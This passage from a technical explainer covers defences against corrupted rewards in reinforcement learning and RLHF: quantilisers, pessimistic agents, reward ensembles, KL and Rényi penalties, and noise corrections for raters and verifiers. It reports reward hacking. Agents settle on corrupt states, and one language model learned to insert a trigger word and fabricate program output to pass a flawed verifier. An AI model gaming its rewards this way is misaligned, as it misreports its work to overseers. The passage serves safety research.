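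These experiments used stated facts about a source, and none trained a model on the feedback it was judging. But either mistake would undo a majority vote. If two of five observers are corrupt, a learner that wrongly dismisses one honest observer is left with a tie.

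## Acting cautiously on a reward that may be wrong

Cross-checking needs several reports about the same state, but many learners have only one score. Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising the same feedback less aggressively, which needs no extra data. The agent gives up some observed reward but is less likely to settle in a state where the reward is false.

### Picking at random from the good options

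A quantiliser picks at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea. The abstract of Taylor's paper, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

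In the simplest version of a CRMDP, the agent can stay in any state. It explores until it has visited every state, then makes a list, S^δ, of the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. It picks one of these states uniformly at random and stays there.

Everitt and colleagues bound the agent's regret under the assumptions of Theorem 16, where at most q states are corrupt and high rewards are common. Every state on the list shows at least δ. In the worst case, q of them are corrupt and worth nothing, so the agent picks an accurate one with probability at least 1 − q/|S^δ|. The best policy earns at most 1 per step, which gives

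regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|)

Raising the threshold improves the accurate states on the list but shortens the list, so the corrupt ones make up more of it. Because high rewards are common, the list has at least (1 − δ)|S| states. Write x for 1 − δ and f for the corrupt fraction q/|S|. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

(1 − x)(1 − f/x) = 1 + f − (x + f/x)

The sum x + f/x is smallest when x = √f, where it equals 2√f. The best threshold is therefore δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and in the long run

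regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 32 states pass it, and the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √0.001)², or about 0.06 per step. With two corrupt states in 1,000, the bound is 0.09, whereas an agent that commits to one favourite reading can lose 0.999. The protection is much weaker in a small world. With two corrupt states in ten, the bound is 0.69, compared with 0.9 for the agent that commits to one reading.

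These figures average over the agent's own random choice. A quantiliser that happens to pick a corrupt state stays there and earns nothing.

### Which kinds of randomness help

In Theorem 16, an agent fails because the one state it prefers is corrupt. A quantiliser has no single preferred state, and whichever q states are corrupt, it picks one of them with probability at most q/|S^δ|.

If corrupt states were distributed at random, an agent that always chose the same state would already be unlikely to choose a corrupt one, and randomising its choice would not help. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on certain others. Shuffling the list first protects against someone who deliberately supplies a slow order, but is pointless if the order is already random. Reward corruption resembles the deliberately chosen order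 even when there is no adversary, because an agent that seeks high observed rewards is drawn to inflated ones.

Many reinforcement learners already act randomly some of the time to explore. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. A soft-max agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. Neither method gives comparable protection, because both randomise over actions, and many actions can lead to the same corrupt state.

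Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the remaining action leads to a state whose observed and true rewards are both 0.9. Both agents prefer the 99 actions, and even choosing an action at random leads to the corrupt state 99 percent of the time. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one.

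The same difficulty arises when an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place and has to choose among whole policies. If hundreds of policies all get their reward from one corrupt state, sampling among the best policies is no safer than taking the top one. Everitt and colleagues define a general quantiliser that groups states into separate sets, each supplying most of the reward for some policy. It then picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy matched to that state's set. The bound 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|) still holds, but it is often weak because an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state. The general version also has to evaluate every policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

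### The gridworld results

The 2017 simulation in which Q-learning spent nearly all its time on a corrupt tile also tested soft-max and quantilising agents. The corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while good tiles were worth 0.9 and empty ones 0.1. The table gives average observed and true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One good tile: observed, true | Two good tiles: observed, true | Four good tiles: observed, true |
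|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92, 0.01 | 0.92, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.01 |
| Soft-max | 0.67, 0.03 | 0.67, 0.07 | 0.66, 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.84, 0.38 | 0.93, 0.59 | 0.92, 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.94, 0.13 | 0.93, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.98, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.50 | 0.92, 0.77 |

With four good tiles, the quantilisers observed about as much reward as Q-learning, but their true reward was more than 70 times as high. That true reward varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because runs that settled on a good tile earned 0.9 per step, while those that settled on the corrupt tile earned nothing.

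The results with one good tile are harder to explain. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and leave the good tile and the corrupt one, so by the definition each quantiliser should have chosen evenly between the two and earned about 0.45. The much lower figures at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 presumably come from how the researchers implemented the agent. The regret bound, which would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 at δ = 0.8, doesn't apply here because it assumes that high rewards are common, and nearly all of these tiles had low rewards.

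Systems much more capable than Q-learning on a small grid can fail in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of gridworld safety tests using language models that were not trained on the tasks. Frontier models systematically collected high observed reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives.

Quantilisation fails when corrupt options outnumber good ones. If nine of the ten options that pass the threshold are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one nine times in ten. Everitt and colleagues speculate that good options outnumber corrupt ones in some of their examples. The boat's circling earned only about 20 percent more than ordinary racing, so a quantiliser could lower its threshold by that much and choose among many ways to win. Seizing a reward channel may take a long and precise sequence of actions, which would make it rare among the available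 policies. But nobody can check these proportions from the observed rewards alone, and corrupt options could outnumber good ones in a task with few legitimate solutions and many easy ways to cheat.

### Assuming the worst

A quantiliser treats all the options above its threshold alike, even if the agent has good reason to doubt some of them. A pessimistic agent uses those doubts by considering several hypotheses about what its actions will lead to and choosing the plan with the best worst case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised Bayesian version that can also ask a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, to act on its behalf.

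The agent's hypotheses are world-models, which predict both observations and rewards. At each step, the agent lists them from most to least probable and keeps just enough to cover more than a fraction β of its belief. Write M_β for the models it keeps and V(π, ν) for the reward that policy π can expect if model ν is right, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then follows the policy that achieves

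max over π of [min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν)]

Suppose a house robot has tried neither the shower nor the kitchen, and considers three hypotheses about the rewards there.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Reward in the shower | Reward in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 36% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

On average, the shower is worth 0.60 and the kitchen 0.48, so an ordinary agent choosing between them would go to the shower. At β = 0.95, the pessimist keeps hypotheses 1 and 2. The shower's worst case is then 0 and the kitchen's is 0.5, so it goes to the kitchen. At β = 0.98, it keeps all three hypotheses. The worst case is then 0 everywhere, so it asks the mentor.

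The agent also asks for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that amount exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin and heads earns twice as much as tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

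The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, a world-model could match the true world until E occurs and then predict zero reward forever. Both models make the same predictions before E, so no earlier observation can favor the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the zero-reward model, so the worst case it considers for causing E is always zero reward afterward. The agent therefore does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, though the agent's models must be able to represent it.

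The probability that the agent never causes E on its own initiative before it has a precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model and c_E is how probable the zero-reward model is relative to it. If w(μ) is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 percent takes a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period in which only the mentor acts would make the true model much more probable, so that less extreme pessimism would be enough.

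A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably see no benefit in tampering that has never occurred. Existing corruption is different, because the world-models predict the reward the agent receives rather than the true reward. If the mentor once steps into the shower and the sensor reads 1, the agent has evidence that the shower gives high reward, and pessimism gives it no particular reason to doubt the sensor.

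### Several reward models instead of one

An ideal pessimist is intractable except with very simple sets of models. Researchers who train language models approximate it by using a small ensemble of reward models in place of the set of plausible hypotheses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine the ensemble's scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean.

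If three reward models give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its mean score is 0.67. An answer that gets 0.6 from all three has a mean of 0.6. Ranking by the mean puts the disputed answer first. Ranking by the lowest score puts the other answer first, by 0.6 to 0.2, and so does subtracting the variance from the mean, by 0.60 to 0.56. The paper argues that these rules are simplifications, and that a reward model should instead output a probability distribution for each answer.

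Pessimism works here only if the reward models disagree about the answers they misjudge. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores can detect an error that all the judges share. If we add any amount h, which can vary from answer to answer, to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores and the disagreement between judges stay the same, so we can't use them to tell which version is true. This argument is close to the one with reversed twin worlds.

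Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage when a system generates K answers and picks the one with the highest mean score. If v measures the spread of the panel's average error, the expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K answers is at most

2√(2v · log K)

The search term grows slowly, rising by a factor of only 1.4 when the number of answers goes from 32 to about 1,000. Adding judges reduces v as long as their errors differ, but any error they share remains.

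In the experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and most of the answers were wrong. Five reward models then chose among the 32 answers to each problem.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean of five judges | 10.0% |
| Lowest of five scores | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

The differences between the judging methods are too small to show that any of them beats the plain mean. The five-judge panel did score 2.8 percentage points higher than the single judges did on average, and it overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. These results come from only one task and one weak generator, but they don't support the view that taking the lowest score is much better than averaging.

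Designers can combine an ensemble with other restraints. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for a training method that learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It estimates the reward of each answer several times, takes the lowest estimate, and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

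### Penalties for drifting

The reference model is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Almost all training on human preferences has used some version of this penalty. It is meant to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where the reward model should make fewer errors.

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

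KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

with the sum over possible answers y. Training maximises the expected observed reward minus β times this quantity, where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), and rescales the result. A stronger penalty therefore means weaker selection for high scores, but does not exclude any answer.

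*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail badly when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof works by moving a small amount of probability to answers with enormous scores.

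Suppose a policy produces answers that score above some high value t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This raises the average score by about 10 for any such t. The table compares the policy's KL divergence from the reference model when the reference model's chance of exceeding t is e^(−t) (light-tailed) and when it is e^(−√t) (heavy-tailed).

| t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail |
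|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

With a light tail, a policy must diverge from the reference model by about the same amount however it gets the extra reward. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. A policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high observed reward while remaining almost identical to the reference model by this measure and providing no more true value.

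The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit too.

Without the independence condition, selecting for the very highest scores can gain nothing, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly right but make large random errors of this kind on mediocre ones. The very highest scores would then go almost entirely to mediocre answers.

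Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. Those models date from 2023, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked.

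One suggested fix is to bound the reward, since a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail. The drawback is that the true reward may itself be heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would penalize a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### A stricter penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the reward as it is and change the measure of drift. They use the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

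D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)]^(α−1)

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so it heavily penalizes an answer that has become vastly more likely, even if that answer is still rare. In the heavy-tailed example, as t rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.01, while the Rényi penalty of order 2 rises from 22 to 977.

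Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average observed reward can rise above the reference model's, provided that the tail is no heavier than exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Under these conditions, the unlimited inflation that Kwa and colleagues found cannot occur. The bound doesn't guarantee that any of the permitted rise reflects an increase in true reward.

To test the penalty, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores whose extremes they had exaggerated. They then evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, these evaluation scores rose at first and then collapsed as the trained model drifted. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores typically rose and levelled off.

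The same pattern appeared when a model trained to attack a reward model searched for token sequences with abnormally high scores. This time the heavier tail came from the reward model's own weaknesses rather than an artificial change. This makes the 2024 measurements less reassuring, because a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may not be light-tailed under attack.

However, the judges in both experiments were also reward models and had errors of their own. All the runs used the same penalty strength, and Rényi divergence above order 1 is always at least as large as KL divergence for the same policy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from penalising drift more heavily overall.

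Rényi penalties are closely related to quantilisers. Under a Rényi limit, the best policy normally discards every answer scoring below some threshold t and multiplies the reference probability of the rest by (score − t)^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2, this multiplier is proportional to the answer's margin above t. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the margin matters less. In the limit, the policy samples answers above the threshold in proportion to their reference probabilities, which is quantilisation with the reference model as the base distribution.

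### What caution costs

A quantiliser that samples from the top 1 percent of a base distribution takes any action at most 100 times as often as the base would. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million tries, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000, however badly the reward misjudges disasters. The same limit applies to good actions, so if the base policy finds a brilliant solution once in a billion tries, the quantiliser finds it at most once in ten million.

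Designers can raise the threshold to get more out of the agent, but this doesn't always work. Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that accepts only options whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted options returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because the agent ends up selecting for large errors instead of quality.

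Pessimism can also reduce performance, because an agent that considers enough bad possibilities finds something wrong with every plan. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent avoids paralysis by asking the mentor. They prove that its requests eventually become rare, but they give no upper bound on how long this takes.

All these methods also need something the designers already trust. The simple quantiliser's base distribution is uniform over states, which is safe only if few of the high-scoring states are corrupt. A drift penalty assumes that the reference model behaves acceptably. If that model already flatters its users, staying close to it preserves the flattery. A pessimistic agent may repeat any disaster that its mentor has already caused.

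A trusted person is hard to use as a reference policy because nobody can write down the probability of everything that person might do. Designers can train an imitator instead, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that penalising drift from an ordinary Bayesian imitator is less robust than penalising drift from the person's own policy. The imitator gives some probability to strange actions that it can't confidently rule out, and an optimiser can exploit them. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which would have the agent avoid anything the person might never do, rather than only what the person is known never to do. Sometimes no policy stays close enough to such an imitator, and the agent then has to ask for help, so people may have to keep supervising it indefinitely.

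## Modelling the errors in human and automated feedback

A learner needs less caution if it can model the errors in its feedback. A rater's random slips need a different correction from a habit of picking the longer answer, and the learner can apply the right one only if its likelihood model describes the error. Many designers therefore represent some of their uncertainty in that model, so that the learner estimates both what people want and how people and grading programs turn those wants into choices and scores.

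### The Boltzmann rule

The usual model of human choice is the Boltzmann rule, which has the same form as a formula in statistical physics. If option a has reward R(a), a person chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

with the sum over all available options b. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3.

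For a choice between two answers, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models trained on human comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a wrong choice falls as the gap in reward grows, so serious mistakes are rare. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated mistakes mislead a learner that relies on this assumption. Under the rule, a person with β = 3 who faces the same choice ten times, with a reward gap of 1, has about one chance in 17 trillion of choosing wrongly every time. A learner that sees ten such mistakes will conclude that the person prefers what they chose.

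### Labels that flip

Some errors have nothing to do with the gap between the options. A rater may click the wrong button or misread the instructions. The standard model of such errors flips each label with a fixed probability ε. If a share p of raters really prefer answer A, the share of labels in favour of A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With ε = 0.2, an observed share of 62 percent means a true share of (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6, or 70 percent. But a true share of 65 percent with ε = 0.1 also predicts 62 percent, as does 80 percent with ε = 0.3. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between these cases, so the designers have to get ε from another source.

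*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let L(w, l) be the training loss when the label favours answer w over answer l. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

This corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. The denominator shrinks as ε approaches one half, so the correction magnifies chance variation in the data. At one half, the observed labels carry no information about the correct ones.

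The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it between 20 and 40 percent. Across these two ranges, an observed share of 62 percent could mean a true share anywhere from 63 to 100 percent.

Because nobody can observe the true noise rate, Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They prove that their corrected loss recovers the right preferences even if the designers set the rate too high. To test the loss, they had a language model write 20 responses to each prompt and a reward model pick the best. GPT-5 then compared that response with the language model's default output. The table shows how often the chosen response won, with and without extra flipped labels in the reward model's training data.

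| Model and task | Extra labels flipped | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 0% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 40% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 0% | 63.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 40% | 43.9% | 58.2% |

The gains are substantial, but the extra flips were random, which is the kind of error the method assumes. Overestimating the noise is also safe only if one answer in each pair is certainly better, which is a strong assumption. If people split 70 to 30, the labels may contain no errors at all. But designers who allow for 40 percent noise would expect even a unanimous preference to produce only 60 percent agreement, so the corrected model treats the 70 percent as unanimous and the minority's real preference as error.

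Flip rates also vary between comparisons, since raters make more mistakes on hard questions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds a separate rate for each example into the loss. Wang and colleagues show that a single rate is enough if it is at least as high as the highest rate for any example and below one half. The skimming rater is outside this limit, because that rater's flip rate is 100 percent on every pair where the shorter answer is better.

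An attacker can flip whichever labels will do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore assume only that the attacker has flipped at most K labels, not that the flips are random. One of their methods removes the K pairs with the greatest influence on training, and another reduces their weight. Both methods also reduce the influence of some unflipped labels, and the bounds that Yang and colleagues prove count this loss separately from the damage done by the flips that remain.

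### Grading programs

Automatic graders, or verifiers, supply the reward when developers train language models on mathematics and code. A verifier can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one, and the two error rates often differ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in one number, Youden's index:

J = (share of right answers passed) − (share of wrong answers passed)

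A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. If both error rates are ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped labels.

The training method they study compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward, p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

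Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers die out or take over, and the size of J affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", and their experiments on Python programming showed the predicted reversal at J = 0.

Most verifiers have a J above zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. By the "rate, not fate" argument, training with either verifier should eventually produce equally good models.

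Other results contradict this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added errors to the grading of school mathematics problems and found that the loss of accuracy persisted even when the model made many more attempts at each problem. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noisy grading leads to a strictly worse final result when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, because a weaker signal can't move the model as far against the penalty. Gupta and Joshi note that the more optimistic result holds without such a penalty.

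If designers know both error rates, they can undo the average distortion. Let r̃ be the verifier's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and ρ the share of wrong answers it passes. The corrected reward is

(r̃ − ρ) / J

If a verifier passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The corrected reward is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, for a pass and −0.3/0.6, or −0.5, for a fail. A right answer then receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and used a correction based on the same idea. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and up to 1.5 in programming.

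### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Both the theory and the corrections assume that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of errors that depend on something the model controls. They trained language models on long sums with a verifier that also passed any answer containing a certain word.

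When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended with 0.6 percent of its answers correct, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still did most of the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. Adding the word did not interfere with the arithmetic, but every answer passed, so the reward no longer favoured correct ones.

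J is close to 1 while "python" is rare, but it falls to 0 once every answer contains the word, because the verifier then passes everything. Rejecting correct answers is less dangerous, because the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. One model in these experiments began answering in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers written in English.

Natural faults do not always grow in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through, and the model did not learn to exploit them more often, even in a run twice as long. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error, which no single error rate captures. They also report that one correction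 failed on wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own mistakes, even with the true noise rates.

### When agreement becomes suspicious

A Bayesian learner can assign some probability to the channel being corrupt instead of assuming a fixed error rate, and even a small probability makes a large difference.

Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether a plan is good, and assumes that each report on it is 90 percent accurate and independent of the others. Each favourable report multiplies the odds that the plan is good by nine. After ten favourable reports, the odds are 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one.

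Now let the designers add a 1 percent chance that the channel always reports "good". If the plan is good, the probability of ten favourable reports is

0.99 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.01 = 0.355

and if it is bad, the probability is

0.99 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.01 = 0.010

The odds are the ratio of these figures, about 35 to one. More favourable reports then make matters worse.

| Favourable reports in a row | Odds that the plan is good, fixed likelihood | Odds with a 1% chance of a stuck channel | Probability that the channel is stuck |
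|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 67 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 35 to 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 13 to 1 | 14% |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 80% |

A channel that is 90 percent accurate should produce about five unfavourable reports in fifty, even about a good plan. Fifty favourable reports in a row have a probability of only half a percent, so a stuck channel becomes the more likely explanation, and its reports provide no information about the plan.

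One unfavourable report would prove that the channel is not stuck. Nine favourable reports and one unfavourable one therefore give odds of 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one, which is far stronger evidence than ten favourable reports.

This protects the learner only against the fault the designers thought of. Suppose the corrupt channel instead reports "good" nine times in ten, whatever the plan is like. It then produces the same mixture of reports as an honest channel would for a good plan, so an occasional unfavourable report no longer rules out corruption. If the designers give this fault a 1 percent chance, no run of reports can raise the odds that the plan is good above 100 to one. If they leave it out, the odds rise into the billions as before.

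### What people want and how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't separate people's errors from their preferences by observing their behaviour alone.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even if it knows this policy completely, and so can predict everything the person would do, the policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner could produce π regardless of the reward.

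Take the chess player who loses a piece whenever the clock runs low. All of these explanations predict the same moves.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| She wants to win | Good, but careless when short of time |
| She wants to lose | The reverse of the first planner |
| She wants to make exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the most rewarding action |
| She hates making exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the least rewarding action |
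| She wants nothing | Makes these moves regardless |

The CIRL robot misjudged a person's attempts to leave because its view of them was faulty. Even a learner that sees every move correctly can't choose between these rows.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that produces any planner and reward can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three rows, so those rows are always among the simplest explanations. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses two signs. A learner that preferred simple explanations might therefore work to make the player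 lose.

The first row is probably more complicated than the degenerate ones, because a realistic planner would have to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first row is more complicated, but they don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

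People routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that were not learned from observation alone. For example, people assume that a player who groans at losing a piece didn't mean to lose it. A learner may still be able to infer preferences from behaviour once somebody has supplied a few such assumptions, but they show that more data can't replace them.

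The same ambiguity arises in practical statistics. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability alongside the reward. In their model, the probability of preferring one answer depends on the rater's reliability multiplied by the difference in reward. A reliability of 2 and a difference of 1 therefore predict the same choices as a reliability of 1 and a difference of 2, or a reliability of −1 and a difference of −2. The last pair would describe a rater who tends to prefer the lower-reward answer, and a reward with its sign reversed. Liu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing part of the reliability formula in advance.

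### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

One useful assumption concerns the people who write reward functions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write a reward that works well in the situations they had in mind. The learner treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, using the Boltzmann rule with reward functions in place of actions:

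P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here r̃ is the written reward, r* the true reward, and M the environment the designer had in mind. V is the expected true reward of a robot that follows r̃ in M.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. A robot that takes this reward literally goes straight across any lava it meets. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map, so her reward function is no evidence that lava is safe. It draws several possible rewards from its posterior and plans for the worst of them, which takes it around the lava.

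The method also worked when two sensors had always agreed on the designer's map but disagreed about lava, which one of them classified as a target. The robot avoided the lava and went to a target that both sensors recognised. The task was harder when the robot had no lava detector and the reward depended on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for a target, but the robot still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally.

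The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should instead ask the designer about unfamiliar things. They also acknowledge that their error model leaves out systematic bias. The method protects against surprises only outside the environment the designer had in mind. The CoastRunners boat learned to circle in the lagoon on its training course, so a learner that assumed its designers had chosen a good reward for that course would take the circling as evidence of what they wanted.

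### What the rater believes

Ratings can also mislead because raters don't see everything. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. From the camera's position, a hand in front of the ball looked like a hand holding it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner model what the rater believes happened. They describe behaviour by features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" and "the hand stopped in front of the ball". If R_f is how much the person values feature f, the true value of some behaviour ξ is

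G(ξ) = Σ λ_f(ξ) · R_f

where λ_f(ξ) is how strongly the feature is present. The rating after observation o is

G_O(o) = Σ b_f(o) · R_f

where b_f(o) is how strongly the rater believes it is present. A learner that takes the rating literally credits it to stopping in front of the ball. A learner that knows the rater's beliefs credits it to grasping, and so gains no reason to hover.

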